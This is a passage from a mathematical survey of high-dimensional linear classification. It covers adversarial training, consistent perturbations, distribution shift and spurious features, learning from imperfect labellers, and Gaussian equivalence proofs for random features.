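p/n > min over t of E[(√(1 + t²)(G + e) − t|μ|)₊²]

Setting e = 0 gives the ordinary threshold. In the running example, e = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.130 to about 0.373. With 1,000 samples, a classifier needs about 373 features to fit all the training labels with every example at least 0.5 from the boundary. For other norms, the threshold depends on the spherical width of a set of weight vectors with bounded dual norm. The spherical width is how far the set extends in a random direction, on average.

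### When adversarial training changes ordinary accuracy

Robust separability also determines how L2 adversarial training affects accuracy on unperturbed inputs. When the data are robustly separable, gradient descent converges in direction to the shortest w with yᵢw′xᵢ − eD ≥ 1 for every example. For L2 perturbations, this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, because subtracting e from the margin of every unit vector does not change which one has the largest margin, so adversarial training does not change the direction of w. In the running example at p/n = 1, every training perturbation size up to 1.07 gives the same classifier, with a test error of 16.1%.

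Beyond that point, the data are no longer robustly separable, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that stronger L2 training improves ordinary accuracy. The gain comes from regularisation rather than from preparing for an attack. As e approaches the length of μ̂, which is √(|μ|² + p/n) or about 1.80 here, the weights shrink to zero and training reduces to averaging, as it does under a heavy ridge penalty. The test error therefore falls from 16.1% at e = 1.07 to 10.6% at e = 1.80.

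L∞ training behaves differently. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi simulated it with normally distributed entries in μ:

- When the data are robustly separable, it lowers ordinary accuracy.
- When they are not, accuracy first rises with the training size and then falls, with a turning point that depends on p/n.

The same happens for L1. A likely reason for the L∞ losses is that the implicit lasso penalty favours sparse weights, while the signal in these simulations is spread over all the features.

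Taheri and colleagues vary the sizes of the training and test perturbations separately. They find that the training perturbation that gives the lowest robust error is usually larger than the test perturbation, especially when data are scarce. A plausible reason is that scores are higher on training examples than on test inputs, so a perturbation that can change the classification of only a few training examples can change that of many test inputs. For L2 perturbations of an isotropic mixture, the best training perturbation size is the same for every test perturbation size, because the same direction of w always minimises robust error.

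Taheri and colleagues find that L∞ training lowers ordinary accuracy when samples are very large. This drop remains even with unlimited data, because the shifted margin favours weights that are not proportional to μ.

### Features that are useful but easy to attack

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict for L2 perturbations if the features have unequal variances. Suppose μ has a component of 1.06 in a direction where the noise has variance 1, and a component of 0.34 in another direction where the noise has variance 0.1. Either direction alone gives an error of 14.4%, and the best combination gives 6.7%. But an attacker with e = 0.5 can move an input by more than 0.34 in the second direction, enough to reverse its signal on average.

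| Weight on the low-variance direction, relative to the other | Test error | Robust error, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16 (most accurate) | 6.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.7 (most robust) | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 28.8% |

The most accurate classifier relies heavily on the fragile direction. The most robust one still uses it, but much less.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses the conflict between accuracy and robustness in a teacher-student model whose features come in blocks that differ in variance, importance to the teacher, and exposure to attack. The usefulness of the features is the average of the teacher's signed score, and their robustness is the same average after the worst perturbation. The paper splits the robust error into the ordinary test error and a boundary error, which is the probability that an input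 is classified correctly but can be pushed across the decision boundary by an allowed perturbation. Aligning the classifier's weight vector w with the teacher's lowers the test error but, at a fixed attack strength, raises the boundary error.

With a single block, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that its effect on both errors is then at most proportional to p/n. This is expected because every reasonable method converges to the teacher's direction with enough data, and there is no other kind of feature to shift weight to.

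With two blocks of features, the choice of which features to defend matters even with unlimited data. Defending the fragile block more heavily lowers the boundary error but raises the test error. This reduces the robust error under weak attacks but can increase it under stronger ones. Defending all features equally works well because the same perturbation already affects low-variance features most. Tanner and colleagues also report good results from uniform defence on the image data sets CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

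If an attack mainly targets directions orthogonal to the teacher, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy, because the classifier doesn't need those directions. For attacks along the teacher's direction, there is a single best perturbation size for training, which in practice has to be found by cross-validation.

Tanner and colleagues also test whether adversarial training is equivalent to a ridge penalty. For small e, it is close to adding two penalties, one on the length of w and one on its squared length, both measured in the geometry of the defence. But even when they tune the ridge penalty to minimise test error, the result depends on the size of the training perturbation.

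### Matching the penalty to the attack

The robust error depends on w through its dual norm, which suggests penalising that norm directly. A Rademacher bound also supports this choice, because under attack it gains a term proportional to e times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derive this bound for attacks that weight directions unequally, and use exact formulas to calculate how much the choice of penalty matters.

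In the teacher-student model with training on L∞ perturbations, consider penalties of the form Σ|wⱼ|ʳ, each at its best strength. The dual-norm penalty (r = 1) beats the ridge penalty (r = 2) when the attack is strong and data are scarce. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the boundary error, since only with r = 1 does this error go to zero as n/p goes to zero. This fits the scaling argument above, because an L∞ attack of size c/√p hardly affects a classifier that uses few features.

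Without an attack, the ridge penalty should be better for these data. At n = p, the best penalty exponent falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack grows, so an exponent between the two is best for moderate attacks. For attacks that weight directions unequally, the dual norm again performs better in simulations with 1,000 features, by a margin that increases with e.

### Perturbations that leave the true score unchanged

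In the teacher-student model, a student that exactly matches a noiseless teacher has zero test error but can still have a large robust error. With identity covariance and an L2 perturbation of 0.5, the robust error is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or 38.3%, which is the fraction of inputs within 0.5 of the teacher's boundary. Moving one of these inputs across the boundary changes its correct label, so it is hard to defend calling this a failure of the student.

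The 2026 paper by Vilucchio and colleagues separates such cases from real failures. A consistent attack changes the model's prediction but leaves the teacher's score w\*′x exactly as it was. Any other attack is inconsistent. For a linear teacher, a consistent perturbation must be at right angles to w\*, so it can only exploit the part of w that does not point along w\*. Let w⊥ be that part. A consistent L2 attack of size e on the input x exists if and only if

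e|w⊥| ≥ |w′x|

An unrestricted attacker needs only e|w| ≥ |w′x| to change the prediction. With identity covariance, |w⊥| equals |w| sin θ, so a consistent attack exists for a fraction 2Φ(e sin θ) − 1 of inputs. A consistent attacker with budget e can therefore change the prediction on the same fraction of inputs as an unrestricted one with budget e sin θ. For other norms, |w⊥| is replaced by the smallest dual norm of w − νw\* over all numbers ν.

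Vilucchio and colleagues define three errors:

- The robust error allows every perturbation of size e.
- The consistent robust error allows only those that leave the teacher's score unchanged.
- The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before such a perturbation.

The boundary error is at most the consistent robust error, which is at most the robust error. For example, a student at 18 degrees to a noiseless teacher has a test error of 10%. With e = 0.5, its boundary error is 7.3%, its consistent robust error is 17.3% and its robust error is 38.9%.

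The same distinction applies to the mixture, where the true log-odds are proportional to μ′x. For averaging at p/n = 1, sin θ is 0.55, and consistent perturbations of size 0.5 raise the error from 10.6% to 16.6%. Perturbations of the same size that are allowed to change the true log-odds raise it to 22.7%.

Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, because an attacker who only has to preserve the label can also push an input towards the teacher's boundary and stop just short of it. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the bound can be loose. For the student at 18 degrees, plane geometry gives an error of 33.8% if the attacker may use any perturbation that preserves the teacher's label, about twice the consistent robust error. Which error is more meaningful depends on the labels.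 The stricter condition is reasonable if the true label becomes uncertain near the boundary, because moving an input there then changes the correct answer.

Consistent attacks exist only because training did not recover w\* exactly. With more data, sin θ shrinks, and in the paper's calculations the consistent robust error falls faster than the robust error. But if the teacher's weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, no estimator can bring the consistent robust error to zero at a fixed n/p, since even the Bayes-optimal one leaves a nonzero angle to w\*. Sparse or discrete weights can be an exception, because exact recovery may become possible above a critical n/p. When variances differ across directions, a classifier whose estimation error lies in low-variance directions is easier to attack than one with the same overlap with the teacher but its error in high-variance directions.

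### The effect of extra features

Experiments on neural networks have given conflicting results on whether adding features makes a classifier more or less robust. Vilucchio and colleagues study the question with a latent variable model, in which the label depends on d hidden variables through a linear teacher and the classifier receives p noisy features. If p is below d, the features reveal only p of the hidden variables. If p is above d, they reveal all of them, and the remaining p − d features are pure noise. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables.

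In one study that tunes both the penalty and the training perturbation, all three errors fall with more data. No single value of p is best for every sample size. With the sample size fixed, the consistent robust error falls as p/n grows over the plotted range, while the consistent boundary error and the robust error stay flat or rise slightly.

These trends do not continue as p/n goes to infinity. For logistic loss and L2 perturbations, the consistent robust error eventually rises and the consistent boundary error eventually falls. The boundary error falls because the ordinary test error approaches 50%, which leaves fewer correctly classified inputs near the boundary for an attacker to flip, not because the classifier becomes more robust. Studies that use different measures or different ranges of p/n could reach opposite conclusions about the same models. A two-layer neural network trained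 on the same data showed the same qualitative trends.

The model also gives extra features an advantage that depends on the attacker perturbing the hidden variables rather than the features themselves. These perturbations do not affect the pure-noise features, so shifting weight onto those features makes successful attacks rarer, although it also adds variance to the score. An attacker who could change the p features directly could use those weights.

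### Adversarial training one example at a time

The results so far describe the minimiser of a training loss. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent during training. Each step uses one fresh example with its worst-case L2 perturbation, and the number of steps is proportional to p. As p grows, the learning curve concentrates around the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. The result covers mixtures of two Gaussian classes whose covariances share their eigenvectors.

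Least squares with a single Gaussian class shows what the perturbation does. It raises the absolute error on an example from |r| to |r| + e|w|. If R is the expected loss r²/2 without perturbations, the adversarial loss is

R + 0.80e|w|√(2R) + e²|w|²/2

where 0.80 is √(2/π). Let ρ = |w|/√(2R). The gradient is then the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 + 0.80eρ, plus w multiplied by e² + 0.80e/ρ. Adversarial training thus acts like ordinary training with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change with ρ. Sabelli proves that the two risks remain within constant factors of each other, and that if ρ converges, the weights converge to the solution of a ridge regression.

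Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial loss. Ordinary least squares without label noise does have such a rate, because every example's gradient vanishes at the solution. Under attack, each example's error is still at least e|w|, so individual steps continue to move the weights away from the minimiser. This may be one reason adversarial training of neural networks is sensitive to the learning rate.

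### Attacks outside the theory

These formulas show that adding up many features is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to tiny perturbations, even without a neural network or a nonlinear boundary. They are less informative about how attacks on a network work, because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier follows directly from w and, apart from its sign, is the same for every input. In a network it differs from input to input, and in practice attackers search for it with gradient steps that may miss it. As a result, adversarial training can prepare a network for weaker attacks than it will face. Taheri and colleagues name the lack of a closed form for the worst perturbation as the main obstacle to extending their analysis to simple network models, and suggest using a linear approximation of the loss instead.

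Many real attacks are also not small in any of these norms. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely, a rotation changes nearly all of them, and rewording a prompt to a language model is not a vector of small changes. The dual norm of w does not properly measure exposure to such attacks. The consistent errors are also hard to measure outside simulations, because nobody has a formula for the true score of a photograph. In the theory, the attacker changes only individual test inputs, but Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi mention work on attackers who corrupt the training set or shift the whole test distribution.

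The theory is a better fit for a linear classifier on top of a trained network, but e then limits the change in the network's features rather than in the image. A small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features. How large depends on the layers below the classifier, which the theory takes as given.

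## Test data drawn from a different distribution

An attacker changes individual inputs after studying w, but test inputs more often change as a group for reasons unrelated to w, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a company starting to sell in another country. In that case, the earlier formulas for the trained weights still hold, and we only need to recompute the distribution of the test score.

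### Recomputing the mean and variance of the score

Suppose the new inputs of class y are normal with mean yμₜ and covariance Σₜ. The signed score is then normal with

mₜ = μₜ′w and qₜ = w′Σₜw

and the test error is Φ(−mₜ/√qₜ). In the proportional limit, the trained weights behave like Q̃(ημ + γΣ^(1/2)z/√n), as before, so

- mₜ = η μₜ′Q̃μ
- qₜ = η² μ′Q̃ΣₜQ̃μ + (γ²/n) tr(ΣₜQ̃ΣQ̃)

The scalars η and γ and the matrix Q̃ depend only on the training distribution. The mean and covariance of the test distribution are used only in the last step, and they must not depend on the particular training sample.

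In the running example, averaging at p/n = 1 gives m = 2.25 and q = 3.25. Doubling the noise variance at test time doubles q. Turning the test mean by 60 degrees towards a direction unrelated to the training data halves m.

| Test data | mₜ | qₜ | Averaging, p/n = 1 | Unlimited training data | Best possible on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.25 | 3.25 | 10.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
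| Noise variance doubled | 2.25 | 6.5 | 18.9% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Mean turned by 60° | 1.125 | 3.25 | 26.6% | 22.7% | 6.7% |

With the extra noise, no choice of weights gets the test error below 14.4%. The turn leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged, but the classifier's weights now point in the wrong direction, and more training data from the old distribution barely helps.

The turn also makes the test error less predictable at finite n, because the error in w along the new direction now affects it. With n = p = 500, the test error varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points.

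The error formula still requires a normally distributed test score, but the training data need not be Gaussian if the classifier is trained with squared loss. Mai and Liao show that, on a test set with any distribution, such a classifier has the same limiting error as one trained on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances.

### What can change

Covariate shift means that the distribution of the features changes but the probability of each label given the features does not. Neither shift in the table is a covariate shift. Doubling the noise variance halves the true log-odds, from 2μ′x to μ′x, so the decision boundary does not change but every probability moves towards 50%. Rotating the mean changes the labelling rule itself. The two kinds of shift are easier to separate in the teacher-student model, where changing Σ while keeping w\* fixed gives a covariate shift and changing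 w\* changes the labelling rule.

Class proportions can also differ between training and test data. This doesn't affect the balanced classifier without an intercept, because its error is the same on both classes, but it can affect a classifier with an intercept. Suppose 85% of the training examples are positive, and averaging at p/n = 1 uses the best intercept for that proportion. Its test error is 6.6% if the proportions stay the same and 25.0% if they reverse. Changing the sign of the intercept brings the error back to 6.6%, so this shift is easy to correct once someone notices it.

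### Training on labels from an imperfect source

The labelling rule can also change between training and test when another model labels the training data. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyse this case for classification in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. In their main results, the features are standard normal in both training and test. A generator labels the training inputs by the sign of its own linear score, while the test labels follow the true teacher w\*. The student is a least-squares classifier with a ridge penalty.

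The limiting error is again the angle between w and w\* divided by π. If the student uses all the data, the cosine of that angle equals the cosine between the generator and the truth times the cosine between the student and the generator. With ten samples per feature and almost no penalty, the second factor is 0.970. The error is then 7.9% with a perfect generator and 12.6% with a generator that mislabels 10% of inputs. More data can reduce the 12.6% error to 10%, but not below it.

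Discarding some of the training data can lower the test error. In the paper's model, an oracle with a third weight vector scores every training input. Inputs near the oracle's boundary are hard, and those far from it are easy. One curation rule selects examples by difficulty alone, and another also requires the generator's label to match the oracle's. Either rule affects the limiting error only through four averages: the fraction of examples kept, their mean squared oracle score, and the correlations of their labels with the oracle's weight vector and with the component of the generator's weight vector orthogonal to it.

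Dohmatob and colleagues prove which examples to keep, for a fixed fraction, when data are plentiful and the oracle is nearly perfect. Hard examples are best if the generator is nearly perfect too, and easy ones are best if it is not. Working out the formula for difficulty-based curation with a perfect oracle and no penalty gives a sense of the size of the effect:

| Setting | Examples kept | Test error |
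|---|---|---|
| Perfect generator, p/n = 0.01 | All | 2.4% |
| | A random tenth | 7.9% |
| | The hardest tenth | 0.4% |
| Generator wrong on 10%, unlimited data | All | 10% |
| | The hardest half | 8.5% |
| | The easiest half | 0.7% |

Correct labels close to the boundary locate it precisely. Easy examples have large true scores, so they mostly disturb a least-squares fit, which pushes every score toward ±1. With a flawed generator, the wrong labels cluster near the boundary, and only about 0.3% of the labels in the easiest half are wrong.

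This result depends heavily on the oracle. The oracle has access to the true rule, so its choice of examples carries information that the generator lacks. If the generator picks its own easy examples, the student converges to the generator, and the error stays at 10%.

The paper's advice on when to discard data is less well supported than its formula. In its simulations, keeping all the data is best in three of four regimes, and keeping the hard examples is best only when data are abundant and the generator is perfect. But the settings stated for the perfect generator are contradictory. The oracle has a cosine of 1 with the truth and 0.5 with the generator, yet a perfect generator is identical to the truth, so the two cosines must be equal. When the oracle and generator are both perfect, discarding helps even at two samples per feature, where dropping the easiest fifth of the examples lowers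 the error from 20.6% to 15.8%.

In an ImageNet experiment, easy examples worked better when the generator had learned from 160,000 images, and hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million, as predicted. However, one pretrained model supplied both the labels and the difficulty scores, and in that case the linear formula predicts no benefit from curation once data are plentiful. Dohmatob and colleagues also cite a language model that did better on a mathematics contest after training on 1,000 selected examples than on the full 59,000 (56.7% against 53.3%). This result fits the theory, but they interpreted it that way after the fact.

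### Classification: when the two errors move together

In the running example, both shifts in the first table multiply m/√q by a constant. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) proves this for isotropic mixtures in general. If the test mean is αμ plus a vector in a random direction, and the noise standard deviation grows by a factor s, then for any linear classifier

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/s) Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

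The difference shrinks like 1/√p, so a plot of accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it, with both axes transformed by Φ⁻¹, is a straight line. Its slope is 0.71 for the doubled variance and 0.5 for the turned mean. The classifier that is best before the shift is therefore also best after it.

For covariate shift in the teacher-student model, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, derive a similar rule. Take identity covariance in training. With a ridge penalty, the trained weights are then a multiple of w\* plus noise spread evenly over all directions. The test covariance rescales the two parts by different amounts. Let R be the average variance of the test features over all directions, divided by their variance along w\*. Then

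tan(π × shifted error) = √R · tan(π × original error)

With R = 5, an error of 10% becomes 20%. Doubling the whole covariance leaves R at 1 and doesn't change the error, because the teacher's score grows along with the student's. In the mixture, the same doubling does change the error.

Two classifiers with equal error on the old data have equal error on the new data, even if they were trained with different losses, penalty strengths, sample sizes or levels of label noise. If the test inputs also vary in directions in which the training inputs do not, the error on the new data cannot fall below a certain level. That level is 11.5% when an eighth of the variance of the teacher's score comes from those directions.

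LeJeune and colleagues show that the relation fails if one measures test performance by log loss or hinge loss instead of the error rate. The model with the lowest validation log loss may therefore not be the best one for the new data. The relation also fails with a lasso penalty, except for shifts with R = 1.

Unequal training variances can also break it. In the previous section's example with variances of 1 and 0.1, the most accurate classifier had an error of 6.7% and the most robust one 10.3%. Adding independent noise of variance 0.5 to both features at test time reverses the order, with errors of 21.9% and 16.7%. *Accuracy on the Line* reports the same sensitivity in CIFAR-10 images, where accuracies before and after the shift correlated much better when the added noise had the covariance of the images than when it was isotropic.

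A straight line in real data is weak evidence for the Gaussian model. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fits ImageNet results almost equally well with a piecewise-linear curve on untransformed axes, and argues that similarity between models is enough to produce such trends.

### Regression: random features under covariate shift

The most detailed analysis of covariate shift is for regression with squared test error. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) starts from unpenalised linear regression with p below n and label noise of variance σ². Covariate shift multiplies the usual limiting error, σ²/(n/p − 1), by (1/p) tr(ΣₜΣ⁻¹), which averages the ratio of test variance to training variance. If half of the features have variance 1 and half have 0.1, and the two groups swap variances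 at test time, this factor rises from 1 to 5.05. The error rises because the features that vary most at test time varied least in training, so their coefficients were estimated least accurately.

This suggests a way to order shifts. A shift is hard if the ratio of test to training variance falls as the training variance rises, and the total variance is at least as large as before. Many shifts are neither hard nor the opposite, and their effect depends on the model.

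The main results concern a random-feature model, which passes a d-dimensional input through fixed random weights and a nonlinearity to produce p features, then trains only a ridge regression on them. In the limit where n (the sample size), d and p grow in proportion, the nonlinear features can be replaced by a linear part plus noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that harder shifts give larger errors when the training and test inputs have the same total variance and the label noise is not too large.

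Once p exceeds n, the error without a penalty falls as p grows, and the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift also shrinks. Extra features raised the error in the running example because each one added new noise. Here, every feature is a function of the same d inputs, so adding features mostly averages out the randomness of the first layer.

Test errors before and after a shift again rise and fall together. As p increases beyond n, the shifted error is an exact linear function of the original error, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Simulations with d = 512 match this result. The relation stays nearly linear with a small ridge penalty, but it is strongly nonlinear when p is below n. LeJeune and colleagues' regression result allows the penalty and sample size to vary, but requires R = 1 instead.

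The penalty is hard to choose in practice. Under a hard shift, tuning it on data from the old distribution can leave a peak in the error as p grows, while tuning it on the new distribution removes the peak. The two penalties converge as p/n goes to infinity, where the best penalty is the same for every shift that preserves total variance. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier formulas for shifted test data to the whole course of training.

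### A spurious feature that reverses sign

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. For example, the background usually distinguishes photographs of cows from photographs of camels, but it is misleading when a cow is photographed in a desert. The hardest case is a feature whose correlation with the label reverses between the training and test data.

The mean in the running example can be split into a core part of length 1.2 and a spurious part of length 0.9, which together have length 1.5. If the spurious part changes sign at test time, m for averaging falls by twice the spurious contribution, from 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25 to 1.44 − 0.81 = 0.63. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) finds the same factor of two in a small example where training leaves some weight on a spurious coordinate.

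| Classifier | Original error | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, p/n = 1 | 10.6% | 36.3% |
| Same, unlimited data | 6.7% | 33.7% |
| Averaging without the spurious feature, p/n = 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same, unlimited data | 11.5% | 11.5% |

More training data barely helps when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses in the test data, because using the feature reduces error on the training distribution. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a two-feature Gaussian model with such a reversal. The reversed group is no harder to classify than the other, but its best weights have the opposite sign on the spurious feature, so no single linear classifier is best for both groups.

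The training method can affect robustness when the core feature alone separates the classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies a Gaussian setting of this kind, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. Linear classifiers that model the features of each class can be more robust in this setting than those that fit the labels directly.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that unpenalised linear regression learns no spurious correlation when n and p are of similar size, and that a ridge penalty introduces a calculable amount. In that model, the label depends only on the core features, so the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known, unlike in the mixture above, where the spurious feature carries information of its own and even the best classifier uses it.

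Spurious features also complicate learning from another model's labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a strong student trained on a weaker teacher's labels, again for regression. Given enough examples, the student outperforms its teacher if the minority group, where the usual correlation fails, is equally common in the teacher's and the student's training sets. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to outperform its teacher even with unlimited examples.

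Reversals also turn the straight lines into curves. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracies on different subpopulations and finds that plotting them on Φ⁻¹ axes makes the relation linear only for data sets without spurious correlations.

### The shift has to be known in advance

Every number above was calculated from a given μₜ and Σₜ. The theory can predict the error under a specified shift, but not which shift will occur. Nor can the training data be used to identify the part of length 0.9 as the spurious one.

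Unlabelled test data would show that one part of the mean has reversed relative to the other, but not which one, because the inputs have the same distribution either way. At p/n = 1, averaging has an error of 36.3% if the part of length 1.2 kept its meaning and the other reversed, and 63.7% if the part of length 1.2 reversed instead. In the second case, more training data raises the error, up to 66.3%. A hundred labelled test examples would easily distinguish the two cases, but they would also estimate the error directly, to within about five percentage points, so no formula would be needed.

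## Replacing real features by Gaussian ones

Nearly every formula so far assumes normally distributed features, but real features rarely are. Word counts are whole numbers, pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and a ReLU unit, which computes max(0, t), outputs zero for about half its inputs. The formulas can still hold for such data because a linear classifier uses the features only through weighted sums, and a weighted sum of many features can be close to normal even if no single feature is.

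### What Gaussian equivalence claims

Suppose the label depends on the input x through a hidden score f and on independent noise, as in the teacher-student model. Gaussian equivalence, as stated in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is the claim that we can replace every pair (f, x) by a jointly normal pair with the same means, variances and covariances without changing the limiting training loss or test error. The covariances between f and x must match because the Gaussian features are related to the label only through them.

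The replacement gives the wrong test error when applied to both classes of the running example at once. Here f is the label itself. The best possible score has a correlation of 1.5/√3.25 ≈ 0.83 with the label, and two jointly normal variables with that correlation have different signs 18.7% of the time, whereas the true error is 6.7%. The replacement fails because it merges the two classes into a single Gaussian. Conditional Gaussian equivalence avoids this by replacing each class separately, with its own mean and covariance.

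Yaakoubi and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "universality" in this literature: that the error rates match those for Gaussian data, that the test score is normally distributed, or that the trained weights are. Gaussian equivalence is the claim about error rates. Most proofs establish it by showing that the test score is normally distributed, although with squared loss the performance can match even when the score is not normal.

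### The four premises

The argument for Gaussian equivalence has four premises:

1. Training loss and test error depend on the features only through scores.
2. For most weight vectors, the score of a fresh input is nearly normal.
3. The trained weights are among those vectors.
4. Exchanging the training examples for Gaussian ones, one at a time, barely changes the minimum of the training loss.

A linear classifier's errors depend on the features only through its scores w′x, because the loss on an example is a function of y·w′x and the penalty does not involve the features. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, use this to replace an average over all p features with an average over the joint distribution of the student's and teacher's scores.

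**Most scores are nearly normal.** Suppose the features are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature then has an excess kurtosis of −2, compared with zero for a normal distribution, and the score has an excess kurtosis of −2 Σ wⱼ⁴/(Σ wⱼ²)². This is −0.004 with 500 equal weights, but about −0.5 if a single weight accounts for half of Σ wⱼ².

In *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Saeed and Montanari (2022) call a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the score of a new input is close to normal for every vector in the set, with an error that vanishes uniformly. For independent features, it is enough that the weight vectors have bounded length and their largest entries tend to zero.

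Spreading the weights does not guarantee a nearly normal score if the features depend on each other too strongly. In one of Saeed and Montanari's examples, each input has a single nonzero feature, chosen at random and equal to ±√p. The features have mean zero and identity covariance, but if every weight is ±1/√p, every score is ±1. Normally distributed weights would give a nearly normal score on the same data, because each score is ±√p times one randomly chosen weight. This is why the premise covers "most" weight vectors, not all.

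Replacing real features by Gaussian ones requires the score to be approximately normal for the trained weights. Training does not choose weights at random, so it may favour exactly the vectors for which the score is not normal. Saeed and Montanari construct such a case with independent ±1 features and a loss that is zero only for scores of ±1. Giving one feature a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0 yields zero loss on every example, which is impossible for Gaussian features when n is large enough relative to p. The replacement can fail in a similar way for ordinary losses when an informative direction is not Gaussian.

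This premise is usually the hardest to prove. Mai and Liao object that, for mixtures, one can't check it from the data distribution alone, because it also depends on the result of training. After training, one can at least compare the largest weight with the length of w, as Saeed and Montanari do in their simulations.

### Swapping examples one at a time

The last premise comes from applying Lindeberg's method, which was developed to prove the central limit theorem. Hu and Lu (2020) apply it to penalised ERM in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. Let Lₖ be the minimum total training loss when the first k examples are Gaussian and the other n − k are original. Then L₀ is the minimum loss on the original data and Lₙ is the minimum loss on the Gaussian data. The proof bounds the difference between Lₖ₋₁ and Lₖ for each k.

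Both of these problems contain the same n − 1 other examples. Train on those alone, and let r be the score that the remaining example gets from the resulting weights. Adding the example moves its score from r to some value a, which costs ℓ(a) for the example itself and about (a − r)²/(2δ) for the disturbance to the others. The minimum over a is the Moreau envelope M_δ(r), so the swap changes the expected total loss by about

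E M_δ(r for the Gaussian example) − E M_δ(r for the original example)

The leave-one-out weights are independent of both versions of the example. If these weights lie in the domain of Gaussianity, the distributions of the two scores differ by order 1/√p, up to powers of log p. After n swaps, the expected average loss has changed by about 1/√p, which vanishes in the limit. A single swap can change the total loss by an amount of order one, but those random changes are negligible once we divide the total by n.

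The leave-one-out weights must be independent of the left-out example, because the scores of training examples under the final weights are not normal even for Gaussian data. Training moves those scores by the proximal map, which makes them non-normal. Hu and Lu show this in simulations with 900 features and 1,800 examples, where the training scores look less normal as the penalty shrinks.

For squared loss, M_δ(r) equals (1 − r)²/(2(1 + δ)), where r is the signed score. Its expectation depends only on the mean and variance of r, so replacing the real features by Gaussian ones requires no central limit theorem. This explains why squared loss is less sensitive to the distribution of the training features.

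Hu and Lu's method requires a strongly convex penalty, which limits how far the weights can move when one example changes. Saeed and Montanari avoid this requirement by changing all the examples together. They train on sin(t)X + cos(t)G, where X holds the original features and G the Gaussian ones, and follow the minimum loss as t goes from 0 to π/2. They bound the change in a smooth approximation of the minimum without tracking the minimiser, so the result also covers non-convex losses.

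### From training loss to test error

Equal training losses do not imply equal test errors. To compare the test errors, Hu and Lu add τw′Σw to the training loss, where τ is a small number. The derivative of the minimum loss with respect to τ, taken at τ = 0, is the value of w′Σw at the trained weights, which is the variance q of the test score. The swapping argument also applies to the modified loss, so the minimum has the same limit for both data sets at every small τ, and hence the same derivative at τ = 0. The covariance between the student's and teacher's scores can be found in the same way, by adding a multiple of it to the loss.

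This step assumes that the limiting minimum has a well-defined slope. Saeed and Montanari give several alternative conditions that concern only the Gaussian problem and can be verified with the min-max theorem. Their result is weaker when many weight vectors fit the data perfectly: it shows that the lowest test error among near-perfect fits is the same for both kinds of data, but not that a particular training method finds weights with equal error.

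The proven rates are slow. Hu and Lu's bound for the error rate of a sign classifier shrinks like p^(−1/8), times powers of log p. Since 500^(1/8) is only about 2.2, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at 500 features. The evidence at that size comes from simulation.

### Random features

The best-studied non-Gaussian features come from the random-feature model, which Tripuraneni and colleagues used for covariate shift. Let a be a raw input with d independent standard normal entries, and let F be a p × d matrix with independent normal entries of variance 1/d. F stays fixed during training. The features are x = σ(Fa), where the activation σ acts on each entry. The dimensions p and d grow in proportion to the sample size n. A noiseless teacher labels the raw input by the sign of w\*′a, with |w\*| = 1.

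Each entry of Fa is close to standard normal, so it is natural to expand σ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under the normal distribution. The first two are 1 and t. Writing ε for a standard normal variable,

σ(t) = c₀ + c₁t + remainder, with c₀ = E σ(ε) and c₁ = E[εσ(ε)]

The remainder has variance c₂² = E σ(ε)² − c₀² − c₁². For ReLU, the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c₂ are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. For tanh they are 0, 0.61 and 0.17, so tanh is closer to linear.

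The remainder is a fixed function of a, yet it acts like fresh noise. Consider two features whose rows of F have inner product ρ, which is typically about 1/√d. Their linear parts have covariance c₁²ρ, and their remainders have a covariance of order ρ². With ReLU and d = 200, these are about 0.018 and 0.0004. The remainders are also uncorrelated with every linear function of a, including the teacher's score. This suggests the Gaussian replacement

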